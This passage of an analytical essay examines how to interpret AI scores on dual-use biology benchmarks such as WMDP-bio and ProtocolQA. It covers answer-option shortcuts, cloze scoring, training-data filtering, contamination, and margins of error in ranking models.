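The article also compares each model with the whole range of experts, which is better than comparing it with an average. GPT-4o did better than 53% of them and o3 was at the 95th percentile, so GPT-4o was typical of the group and o3 was close to its best members. The experts' average of 61% on WMDP-bio doesn't show how a model ranks among them, since some may have scored 80% or more.

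### What "expert level" means

Whether a model reaches expert scores depends on the test. In one report, Meta compared its coding model, Code World Model, with human experts on several tests. The model scored 17 points above the expert baseline on WMDP-bio. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a set of 200 troubleshooting questions, it scored 32.7%, while the median expert, answering only questions relevant to their expertise, scored 33.0%. It scored below the experts on ProtocolQA.

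An expert-level score on WMDP-bio therefore means that a model recalls about as many published facts across six topics as an average member of some group of specialists. On ProtocolQA, it means that the model spots errors deliberately added to published procedures about as often as the people who took the test. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones that occur in a real laboratory, and they note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Neither score shows that a model could replace an experienced laboratory scientist.

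Expert level is also a poor guide to when a test stops being useful. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models described the VCT as saturated because a model had exceeded the expert baseline, which Ho and Berg think was probably a mistake. The highest score at the time was 43.8%, by o3, so models still had a lot of room to improve.

On WMDP-bio, by contrast, models passed the expert baseline immediately, but the test continued to separate weak models from strong ones for a while. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than Zephyr-7B. The test lost most of its value for comparing leading models when they reached the high eighties, far above any human score that developers quote. Even then, some questions may have remained useful. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in such benchmarks no longer provide information about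 new models, but that a group of difficult ones still does, and that recent progress is concentrated there. An overall score averages any such questions with hundreds that almost every model now answers correctly.

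## How models find the right option without the knowledge

A test-taker can sometimes choose the right option without knowing the answer, because the options give it away. The four below belong to an invented question about baking, and the question itself is missing:

> A. It kills the yeast
> B. It lets the yeast ferment sugars and release carbon dioxide, which stretches the gluten and makes the dough rise
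> C. It lets the yeast make sugar from sunlight
> D. It has no effect on the yeast

Most people would pick B because it is by far the longest option and the only one that explains anything. C contradicts basic biology, since yeast is a fungus and can't make sugar from sunlight. Cues like these are shortcuts, because they lead to the answer without the knowledge the writer wanted to test. WMDP-bio has so many shortcuts that some language models can get half the test right without seeing any of the questions.

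### Cues that examiners warn about

The item-writing guide of the NBME, the US National Board of Medical Examiners, lists such cues and warns that they help "testwise" students, who gain marks through their skill at taking tests. One cue is a correct option that is longer, more specific or more complete than the others. According to the guide, writers tend to compose the correct answer first and take more care over it, and many of them are teachers, who like to add caveats and explanations. The problem is probably worse in technical subjects, because the correct answer may need qualifying words to pass review by other experts and the wrong options don't.

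Question writers create another cue, called convergence, when they make the wrong options by changing one part of the correct answer at a time. Suppose a question about dried yeast has the options "warm water and sugar", "warm water and salt", "cold water and sugar" and "hot oil and sugar". Warm water appears twice and sugar three times, so someone who has never baked can choose "warm water and sugar" by counting how often each part appears.

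Sometimes the opposite rule works, and the right answer is the odd one out. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example from a school science test. The question is which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, correctly chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the outlier and was wrong.

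Good distractors are hard to write because the writer has to imagine what someone with a little knowledge would get wrong. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, a study of a Spanish exam, lists implausible distractors among the flaws it adapts from the NBME. On a specialised subject, a distractor can look plausible to a layperson and still contradict a first-year textbook. A model that knows ordinary biology can rule out such distractors, and may be left with only one option even if it knows nothing about the specialised subject. O'Brien and colleagues, who looked for shortcuts in WMDP-bio, print one question in which the correct option is the longest and every distractor gives an enzyme a function inconsistent with its name.

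### The longest option in WMDP-bio

The first measurements of these cues in WMDP-bio came from an unlearning experiment. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) wanted to remove hazardous knowledge using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. To check whether the knowledge was gone, they first needed questions that the model could answer from its knowledge of the facts.

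They found that the longest option was correct in 42% of WMDP-bio questions. If length were unrelated to correctness, the figure would be about 25%. O'Brien and colleagues later scored 46% by always choosing the longest option. The two teams may have measured length or handled ties differently.

Someone who knows no biology could therefore score between 42% and 46% by choosing answers by length. Google's gemma-2b-it, a small model that Farrell and colleagues tested on the full questions, scored 44.0%. A score of 44% on this test is poor evidence that a model knows any hazardous biology, though it doesn't show that gemma-2b-it was choosing by length.

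Farrell and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, keeping only the questions that gemma-2b-it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. This removes any benefit from favouring a letter, since a model that always answered A would be right in only six of the orders. Of the 1,273 questions, 172 met the standard.

When the researchers deleted the question text and retested those 172 questions, the model still chose correctly in all 24 orders on 39 of them (23%), and in at least 20 orders on 72 (42%). A model can therefore choose the same answer in every order without seeing the question. The full test contains at least 39 such questions, and there may be more because the researchers did not repeat the check on the other 1,101.

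Options that combine other options, such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B", also give away answers in WMDP-bio because they are correct most of the time. This may be because a question writer who has thought of several true answers is tempted to use them all. Gemma-2b-it tended to choose combined options whatever the others were. It chose "All of the above" even when that option was moved to the top of the list.

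The cybersecurity part of WMDP may have the same problem. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 of its questions to find out why some answers came back so easily after unlearning. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions (52%) on which a model's accuracy recovered, and in one of the other seven (14%). These numbers are small, so the difference is only suggestive. One correct option spelled out an abbreviation used in its question.

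Question writers can avoid the length cue if they watch for it. When O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new biology questions for another experiment, they told it to try not to make the correct answer the longest.

### Half marks without the questions

In a choices-only test, a model must pick one of the four options without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on WMDP-bio with three models that anyone can download. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout scored 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B scored 50.12%, all about twice the chance score of 25%.

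Models might recognise the right options because they saw WMDP-bio in training and memorised it. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 to check this. Its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, and it scored highest of the three models.

All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, 31.8% of the test. If their successes had been unrelated, I calculate that all three would have been right on only about 14% (0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012), or 179 questions. The actual overlap was more than twice as large, so the models must have been responding largely to the same cues. Two of them come from Meta's Llama family, which may have increased the overlap a little, but the third, OLMo, comes from a different developer.

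O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. When shown the questions, their unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 73.33% on the 405 shortcut questions and 43.20% on the other 868. Its score on the full test, 52.79%, averages these two results.

The table gives all the scores, including those for six other small models and those from cloze scoring, a method that hides the list of options.

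| Model | All 1,273 | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9B model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.4% | 87.7% | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
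| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

All seven models scored 8 to 10 points lower on the robust questions than on the full test, where shortcuts had raised their scores. The models ranked in the same order on both.

The robust set still contains some cues. Llama 3.3's score of 54.67% corresponds to 696 correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, which leaves Llama 3.3 with 291 correct answers on the 868 robust questions, or 34%. The same calculation gives 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2. These figures are close to chance partly because removing the shared questions lowered all three scores. A fourth model might use cues that one of the three missed.

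The choices-only scores also change how to interpret a low score on WMDP-bio. By my calculation, a model that solved the 405 shortcut questions from the options and guessed blindly at the other 868 would get 217 of those right by luck and score about 49%, only 12 points below the expert baseline of 61%. The experts may have used the same cues, so their score could be inflated too.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct answers from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, which draws on exams such as the US medical licensing test. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where language models wrote many of the extra distractors and guessing among ten options would score only 10%. The three models that O'Brien and colleagues used on WMDP-bio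 scored higher than 39% without special training, but they were much larger than Qwen3-4B, so the comparison only hints that WMDP-bio's options reveal more about the correct answers than MMLU's do.

### Scoring each answer separately

Cloze scoring tests a model without showing it the list of options. The tester gives the model the question followed by one of the four answers and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer. The tester repeats this for the other three answers and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Because the answers never appear together, the model can't use clues such as one answer being longer than the rest or being the odd one out.

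Raw probabilities would favour short answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each additional token usually makes the product smaller. Suppose a model gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, and each token of a four-token answer 0.6. The products are 0.25 and about 0.13, so the short answer wins even though the model found every token of the long one more predictable. O'Brien and colleagues correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the length of the answer:

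score = log *P*(answer | question) / length

With length in tokens and natural logarithms, the long answer scores −0.51 and the short one −0.69, so the long answer now wins.

This method doesn't work for questions that make sense only with the options. "Which of these rotors is the heaviest?" can't be answered without the list of rotors, and the answer "Both A and C" means nothing without the other options. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find such questions and excluded 197, which left 1,076.

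Scores fell sharply under cloze scoring. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct dropped from 72.4% on the full test to 46.3%, and none of the seven models reached 50%. The order of the models also changed, with Tulu-3 8B overtaking Llama.

Shortcuts probably account for only part of this drop. A model may have learned a fact but assign a low probability to the answer's wording, so cloze scoring probably underestimates its knowledge. Cloze scoring may also leave some cues in place, since an answer that contradicts basic biology can look improbable on its own. The method requires token probabilities, so outside testers can't use it on many leading models.

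### Guessing the missing question

Someone who saw only the four yeast options could probably work out that the question was why bakers leave dough in a warm place, but doing so takes some knowledge of baking. A model that reconstructs a question from its options and then answers it is also using knowledge, so its success on a choices-only test isn't simply cheating.

Researchers raised this possibility before anyone ran the test on WMDP-bio. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran choices-only tests with four open models on three general benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, the model significantly beat a baseline that always chose the most common answer letter, and larger models tended to do better. The researchers found little sign of memorisation. On two of the benchmarks, the models did worse when they had to judge each option separately, so comparing the options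 had been helping them.

The team then asked the models to guess the question and then answer it. They examined 43 school science questions for which LLaMA-2 70B had picked the right option this way and had guessed a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of these cases, the guess had the same meaning as the original question.

Newer models seem to be much better at this. In *Test-Time Reasoners*, Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote while answering from the options alone. Some of it was shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest". More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or tried to infer the question. When models inferred a question and then chose correctly, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time on the same science benchmark and 77% on MMLU. When they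 chose wrongly, it matched 9% and 13% of the time. Written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, so the researchers treat it as soft evidence.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this objection into a tool for checking benchmarks. Three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and another model compares the guess with the original. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and the guess doesn't match. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts after this check.

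On this argument, there are at most 405 questions in WMDP-bio that all three models solved through shortcuts rather than knowledge. Chandak and colleagues treat choices-only scores as a lower limit on the share of questions that can be solved from the options alone, because a better model might solve more. Both claims can be true, since a choices-only test may miss some questions whose options give away the answer and may also count some that a model answered through real knowledge.

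However, I think BenchMarker's check can miss real shortcuts, because its models choose an answer before they guess the question. A model could pick the yeast answer for its length, then easily work out the question from that answer. The guess would match, and the tool would not flag the shortcut. The model that compares the questions also makes mistakes, agreeing with human annotators on 82% of a sample.

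The BenchMarker audit covered 12 benchmarks but not WMDP, so it doesn't show how many of the 405 questions would pass. Other evidence from WMDP-bio is mixed. Choosing the longest option gives the right answer on more than 40% of the questions and requires no knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues' most heavily filtered model scored 49% on the shortcut questions, 24 points below the unfiltered one. Knowledge therefore helps on those questions, though a model with little of it can still score far above chance.

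### Why weak models gain more than strong ones

A shortcut raises a model's score only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. A strong model would answer most of the 405 shortcut questions correctly anyway, so shortcuts add little to its score. They add more to a weak model's score, which then overstates what the model knows.

The most that the shortcut questions can add to a high score is easy to work out. Let *s* be a model's score on the full test, and suppose it gets all 405 shortcut questions right. Its score on the robust questions, *r*, is then

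*r* = (1273*s* − 405)/868

and the difference between the two scores is

*s* − *r* = 405(1 − *s*)/868 ≈ 0.47(1 − *s*).

Removing the shortcut questions would lower the score of a model at 90%, such as Grok 4.6, by at most 4.7 points, to 85.3%. A model at 87% would lose at most 6.1 points. Removing these questions would therefore give strong models little extra room to improve. Changing the format may do more. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) lowered strong models' scores by adding options and pairing questions.

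The contrast with weak models is clearer after correcting for guessing, which estimates the share of answers a model knows. For the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model, the estimate is 37% on the full test and 24% on the robust questions. If the robust questions are the fairer measure, the full test overstates this model's knowledge by about half. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the estimates are 63% and 53%, an overstatement of about a fifth. For a model that scores 90% on the full test, they are 87% and at least 80%, an overstatement of at most 8%. These figures may exaggerate the effect of shortcuts, because questions with obvious cues may also be about easier facts.

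Frontier models may also find cues that the three models in the choices-only test missed, though more reasoning doesn't seem to help much with this. *Test-Time Reasoners* (Balepur et al.) found that GPT-5 Mini's choices-only scores rose only slightly when it reasoned for longer. Even if a frontier model could score 65% on WMDP-bio from the options alone, it would still need the questions to reach 90%.

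Shortcuts thus help explain why small models came so close to the expert baseline, or passed it, but they explain little of the difference between scores of 50% and 90%. A model that scores 90% gets at least 740 of the 868 robust questions right, whereas blind guessing would get 217. Most of the other 523 correct answers must come from what it learned in training.

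## How much of the tests was already in the published literature

A language model can do well on a biology test because its training data included the literature the questions were drawn from, because its training data included the test itself, or because it can look up the literature while answering. Discussions of benchmarks often confuse these three explanations.

Source overlap means that the facts behind the questions appear in the model's training text. The model then has real knowledge, though it may not understand the facts or be able to use them. Contamination means that the training text contained the test questions themselves, perhaps with the answers. A high score may then reflect memory of the test and predict little about how the model would do on other questions on the subject. Look-up means that the model finds answers with a search tool during the test, so the score measures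 the model and the tool together.

### The papers behind WMDP-bio

Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of their biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably also in the models' training data, and they warn that memorised facts may be over-represented in this part of the benchmark. On a four-option question, a model that has memorised a fact can score as well as one that understands it.

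They also released a collection of 24,453 papers from PubMed, including those the question writers had used, so that researchers could test unlearning methods on relevant text. But they did not say which question came from which paper, as O'Brien and colleagues note, so outsiders can't count how many of the 1,273 questions can be answered from the collection.

*SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, attempts a rough count. The researchers checked whether any word of at least seven characters in each correct option appeared anywhere in the collection. They found a match for 92.9% of WMDP-bio questions, compared with 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, which they checked against a separate set of documents. These figures are upper limits, because almost any long biological word appears somewhere in 24,453 biology papers, whether or not one of them answers the question. The researchers read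 five of the cybersecurity matches and found that only one was real. They did not inspect the biology matches.

To answer one of those five cybersecurity questions, a model has to work through a short program and predict its output, because no document contains the result. WMDP-bio mostly tests facts that someone has already written down, which probably helps explain why GPT-4 started 30 points higher in biology than in cybersecurity.

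Published sources may also explain why rival companies' models ended up with nearly the same score. The companies all train on enormous amounts of public text and have access to the same papers. Once their models can retain most of the papers' contents, they will tend to learn the same facts.

### Training models without the subject

Overlap between the tests and the published literature doesn't prove that models learned the answers there, since they might reason their way to some of them. The best way to find out is to train models that differ only in whether their training data covers the subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

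Each of their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the other 50 billion from a mixture with more science and questions and answers. One model trained on the unfiltered text. To filter the text for the others, the researchers used WMDP's papers. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and kept 6,178 terms after further checks.

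The strict version of the filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the second. A lenient version sent the same documents to a second program and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

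Strict filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio Robust, the 868 questions without the known shortcuts, from about 43% to about 35%. With cloze scoring, which hides the list of options, accuracy fell from 36.34% to 24.44%, about the same as blind guessing. The average on four general tests hardly changed.

| Filter in first stage | Filter in second stage | Robust questions | Cloze scoring | General average |
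|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Lenient | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Lenient | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models scored within three points of one another on both biology measures, so the result doesn't depend on one unlucky training run. The researchers also gave one filtered model and the unfiltered model extra training on 98,764 documents in multiple-choice format. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points, so lack of practice with the format doesn't explain the result.

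Strict filtering removed about two-fifths of the unfiltered model's lead over chance on the robust questions, and all of its lead under cloze scoring. The filtered model's remaining lead on the robust questions may have little to do with knowledge of the subject. Llama 3.3 scored 34% on the same 868 questions when it saw only the answer options, so leftover cues in the options could account for most of the filtered model's 35%.

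### What the experiment leaves open

The results are strong evidence that a model of this size gets most of its WMDP-bio knowledge from text about dual-use biology and closely related subjects. They are weaker evidence about the 24,453 papers themselves, because the strict filter removed far more than those papers, taking out about 34.5 million documents in the first stage alone. Its list included ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", and fewer than half of the documents it flagged on one of the researchers' test sets were about the target subjects.

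The filtered models resisted further training on the WMDP papers, but that training made only two passes through them. A small model may need to be trained on a fact more often than that, and in lectures and news stories as well as papers, before it can recall the fact. But the later training also changed the models in much smaller steps than their earlier training did, which slows learning.

*DETER* (2026) suggests that such ignorance may be shorter-lived. The study used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, and its largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of PubMed text, roughly the length of a novel, to match the unfiltered model's prediction error. The two results are compatible because predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly without learning many facts.

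Neither experiment shows what filtering would do to a leading model. The models in *DETER* had at most about one billion parameters, and the paper cautions that its trends may not hold for larger models or for hazardous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues list having tested only one model size as a limitation.

Filtering the training data might work less well on a much larger model. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of a common-sense benchmark, cites earlier evidence that models memorise more as they grow and as a text appears more often in their training data, so a large model might learn from stray mentions that the filter missed. It might also deduce some of the removed facts from general biology. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of a 90% score comes from recall and how much from reasoning.

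### Whether models have seen the questions

WMDP-bio has been public since March 2024, so any model with later training data may have read the questions. Memorising a question raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. Suppose a model would score *a* without any contamination and has memorised a random share *c* of the test. Its expected score is then

*s* = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*).

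GPT-4 scored 81.6%. A model that good would gain less than two points by memorising a tenth of the test, and would need to memorise about 46% of it to reach 90% this way. Modest contamination therefore can't explain much of the overall rise in scores, although it could easily change the order of two models a point apart.

Training on the benchmark's questions also can't explain why scores were high from the start, because Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 for the paper that introduced the benchmark, before the questions were public.

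Llama 3.3 provides a similar check for the choices-only test, because its reported training cutoff of December 2023 came before WMDP was published. This check depends on the developer's report being accurate, and the cutoff may not cover material added in later rounds of training. It also doesn't rule out source overlap, because most of the source papers would have been available before the cutoff.

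Direct checks of WMDP-bio and LAB-Bench on newer models are scarce. The obvious method is to search the training data for the questions, but few outsiders have access to it, and *WinoWhat* points out that such a search can miss rephrased copies. Even finding copies may not show how much they affected scores. On WinoGrande, the benchmark that *WinoWhat* examines, earlier researchers found 1.1% of one set of questions online or in a large web archive, but the precise effect is still unknown.

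The 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld would allow a more practical check, because a model that had memorised the public questions should do noticeably worse on the withheld ones. But with so few questions, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about five points, so the comparison would detect only heavy memorisation.

Low scores on some LAB-Bench subsets are evidence against wholesale memorisation. Sixteen months after the test came out, Grok 4.1 still got more than half of CloningScenarios and about two-thirds of FigQA wrong. This evidence applies only to the low-scoring subsets, and it doesn't rule out a smaller amount of contamination in them.

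Li and colleagues suggest writing questions from papers published after a model's training data ends. This would deal with both source overlap and contamination, but only until the developer trained a new model on more recent text, and then someone would have to pay for another set of questions.

### Looking up the answer

The tester can control whether a model is able to look up answers during the test. Look-up access matters most for ProtocolQA, because the correct versions of its altered protocols are public.

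Suppose a published yoghurt recipe calls for cooling the milk to 43°C before adding the bacteria. A test writer changes this to 83°C, explains that the milk never thickened, and asks what to change. Someone who understands fermentation will realise that the heat killed the bacteria, but anyone with a search engine can find the original recipe and notice the different number without knowing why it matters.

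*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) describes two other tests built in the same way, BioLP-bench and OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI avoided the problem by using protocols that were not available online. Laurent and colleagues drew on the public sources protocols.io and Cell Press's STAR Methods for ProtocolQA's successor, but they also let experts submit their own protocols, some of them unpublished.

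A tester who wants to measure troubleshooting on public protocols should turn the search tool off. Tests with other purposes should include it, because researchers often search the literature and a model that does this well is useful to them. Laurent and colleagues report results for their new benchmark both with and without tools. Web search and running code helped substantially with questions about papers, patents and clinical trials. If a score is reported without stating which tools the model had, readers can't tell whether it measures what the model can do with tools or without them.

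Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. This is a good objection to the literal task, since nobody needs a model to repair a procedure that a test writer has deliberately broken. It is a weaker objection to testing the underlying skill. If a cook follows the correct yoghurt recipe with a faulty thermometer, comparing the recipe with the published version won't reveal the problem, but a model that can reason from the failed batch to its cause might find it.

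### Why published facts may still matter

Li and colleagues write that AI could increase the threat from biology in two ways, by opening up new areas of the science or by making existing threats accessible to more people. Published facts matter for the second, so a model that knows the facts in WMDP-bio could add risk even if anyone can find them online.

A fact can be public and still be hard to use. A novice may not know what to search for, understand the paper that contains the answer, or know which of two conflicting papers to trust. A model can take a question in plain language and explain its answer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly argues that help with finding errors in protocols could make weapons development much less technically demanding.

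This argument is plausible, but a test score can't confirm it. The added risk from a model depends on how much more a person could do with it than with the internet alone. WMDP-bio doesn't measure this, because no person takes part. OpenAI's 2024 study of biologists and students came closer by comparing people with and without GPT-4, but it was too small to settle the question.

A high score on published facts shows that a model could save its user some searching and reading, but not how much. Recalling a fact that appears in the first search result saves a few seconds, while recalling one from the supplementary files of an obscure paper might save days. In a WMDP-bio score, each counts as one question out of 1,273.

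## Why scores near the top cannot rank models

Even if all of a model's correct answers came from real knowledge, its score would have a margin of error. The 1,273 questions in WMDP-bio are a small sample of the possible questions about dual-use biology. On another similar sample, the model would score slightly higher or lower by chance. Leading models now often score so close together that chance alone could explain the gap.

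### The margin around one score

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a score of 86% on 1,273 questions, the standard error is 0.97 points and the margin is about 1.9 points.

The difference between two models' scores includes the errors of both. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √2 times the margin for a single score, or about 2.7 points. Two models scoring near 86% must therefore differ by about 34 questions before a tester can say with the usual confidence that one is better.

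Safety teams use the score to judge how much a model knows about a whole field, and for that purpose the 1,273 questions are a sample. Both models answered the same questions, so the one with more correct answers did better on that sample, but it may not know more about the field.

The margin of error shrinks as scores rise, from 2.7 points for a single score of 50% to 1.2 points at 95%, but the room above the score shrinks faster. If the highest realistic score were 97%, there would be room above a model at 86% for only about five more models that each clearly beat the one before, at roughly 88.6%, 90.9%, 93.0%, 94.9% and 96.5%.

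Short tests have much wider margins of error. ProtocolQA has 82 questions, so a score of 79% has a margin of almost 9 points, and two models near that level would have to differ by more than 12 points for us to rank them reliably.

### Meta's four models

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is unusual in giving margins of error with its WMDP-bio scores. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% (± 1.8 points), gpt-oss-120b 86.3% (± 1.9), Qwen3-Coder 83.2% (± 2.0) and Code World Model 78.1% (± 2.3). The table compares each pair of models using these figures, as if their errors were independent.

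| Pair | Gap (points) | Margin for the gap | Separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b | 0.1 | 2.6 | No |
| gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder | 3.1 | 2.8 | Barely |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder | 3.2 | 2.7 | Barely |
| Qwen3-Coder and Code World Model | 5.1 | 3.0 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b and Code World Model | 8.2 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Code World Model | 8.3 | 2.9 | Yes |

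Two models' scores can differ by more than chance would likely explain even when their ranges overlap, so the common check for overlap is too strict. Llama 4 Maverick's range runs from 84.6% to 88.2% and Qwen3-Coder's from 81.2% to 85.2%. These ranges overlap slightly, but the gap between the scores exceeds its margin of error, because chance is unlikely to have raised one score a lot while lowering the other a lot.

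However, the table contains six comparisons, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference between two equally good models. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by six. The margins for the two "barely" rows then rise to 3.6 or 3.7 points, and Qwen3-Coder's score no longer differs significantly from those of the two models above it. The only firm conclusion is that Code World Model did worse than the other three.

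Meta estimated its margins with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new set of test questions. A program picks questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original, and calculates the model's score on them. It does this 1,000 times and measures how widely the scores vary. On tests that Meta ran several times, the program also picks at random from the model's answers to each question.

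Those repeated runs matter because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Meta ran WMDP-bio once, and every model except Llama 4 Maverick answered with some randomness. If a model is unsure about 200 questions and gets each right half the time, two runs would typically differ by about 8 questions, or 0.6 points, which is six times the gap between Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

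This kind of margin doesn't include variation caused by the tester's choices. Code World Model's ProtocolQA score ranged from 48.6% to 53.1% when Meta tried six different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question).

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If several came from one paper, a model that had learned the paper would tend to get them all right, and the test would in effect have fewer than 1,273 questions. Outsiders can't correct for this without knowing which paper each question came from. The problem may be widespread, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

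### Comparing answers question by question

A tester can narrow the margin without writing any new questions by comparing the two models' answers to each one. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong count. If these make up a share *d* of the test, the margin for the gap is approximately

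1.96 × √(*d*/*n*).

If two models each scored 86% and their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 24% of the questions, which gives the earlier margin of 2.7 points. The margin falls to 1.7 points if that share is only 10%, and to 1.2 points if it is 5%. Leading models probably share many of their mistakes, since they were trained on much of the same published text and face the same badly written questions.

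This could settle the uncertain comparisons in Meta's table. If exactly one of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder was right on 12% of the questions, the margin of error for the gap between their scores would be 1.9 points, or about 2.6 after correcting for six comparisons. Their 3.2-point gap would then be clear evidence that Llama 4 Maverick was better on this kind of question.

A question-by-question comparison could not tell Llama 4 Maverick from gpt-oss-120b, whose scores differ by about one question. It probably would not tell Grok 4.5 from Grok 4.6 either. Their scores were 0.9 points apart, a gap that would exceed its margin of error only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than about 35 questions.

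*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers who compare models report the difference between each pair's scores, the standard error of that difference and the correlation between the two models' scores. Developers usually publish only total scores, which don't give others enough information to calculate these figures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should release results for every question. Doing so for WMDP-bio would add little danger, because the questions and answers are already public and the results would show only which questions each model got right.

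### Why the real maximum is below 100%

A model with perfect knowledge of biology would probably still miss some WMDP-bio questions. The answer key may be wrong, or two options may be equally good. Other questions go out of date, just as a count of Saturn's moons does when astronomers find another. Each such question lowers the highest score we can expect from a knowledgeable model.

There seems to be no published audit of WMDP-bio's answer key. The closest comparison is the virology section of MMLU, an older benchmark. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions. About 30% of the virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, and most of the other flawed ones were unclear. Many of the questions with wrong answer keys were simple, so the researchers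 suspect that something went wrong when the benchmark's makers copied questions from a textbook.

These errors made models look less knowledgeable than they were. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all 100 virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the 43 without errors. The rise of about 30 points is strong evidence that the errors mattered. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first, which Gema and colleagues present as evidence that errors distort rankings. But the new ranking is not much better than the old one, because the ten models' scores on the 43 questions range only from 37 to 40 correct answers.

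WMDP-bio's answer key must have far fewer errors than that. Experts reviewed every question, whereas students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources. Grok 4.20 also agreed with the key on 91% of the questions, so at most about 9% of the key's answers can be wrong, not counting any where the model made the same mistake as the question's writer or had memorised the key.

*Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests knowledge of the UK government's public health information, gives a more typical error rate. Reviewers checked 800 of its questions and estimated that 5.5% of the full set were invalid or ambiguous. In most of these, another option was as good as the marked answer, so a knowledgeable model would still choose the marked answer about half the time. The researchers therefore estimated a maximum score of about 97%. If WMDP-bio had the same error rate, about 70 of its questions would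 be flawed and its maximum would also be about 97%. If the marked answers to all 70 were wrong, the maximum would be 94.5%.

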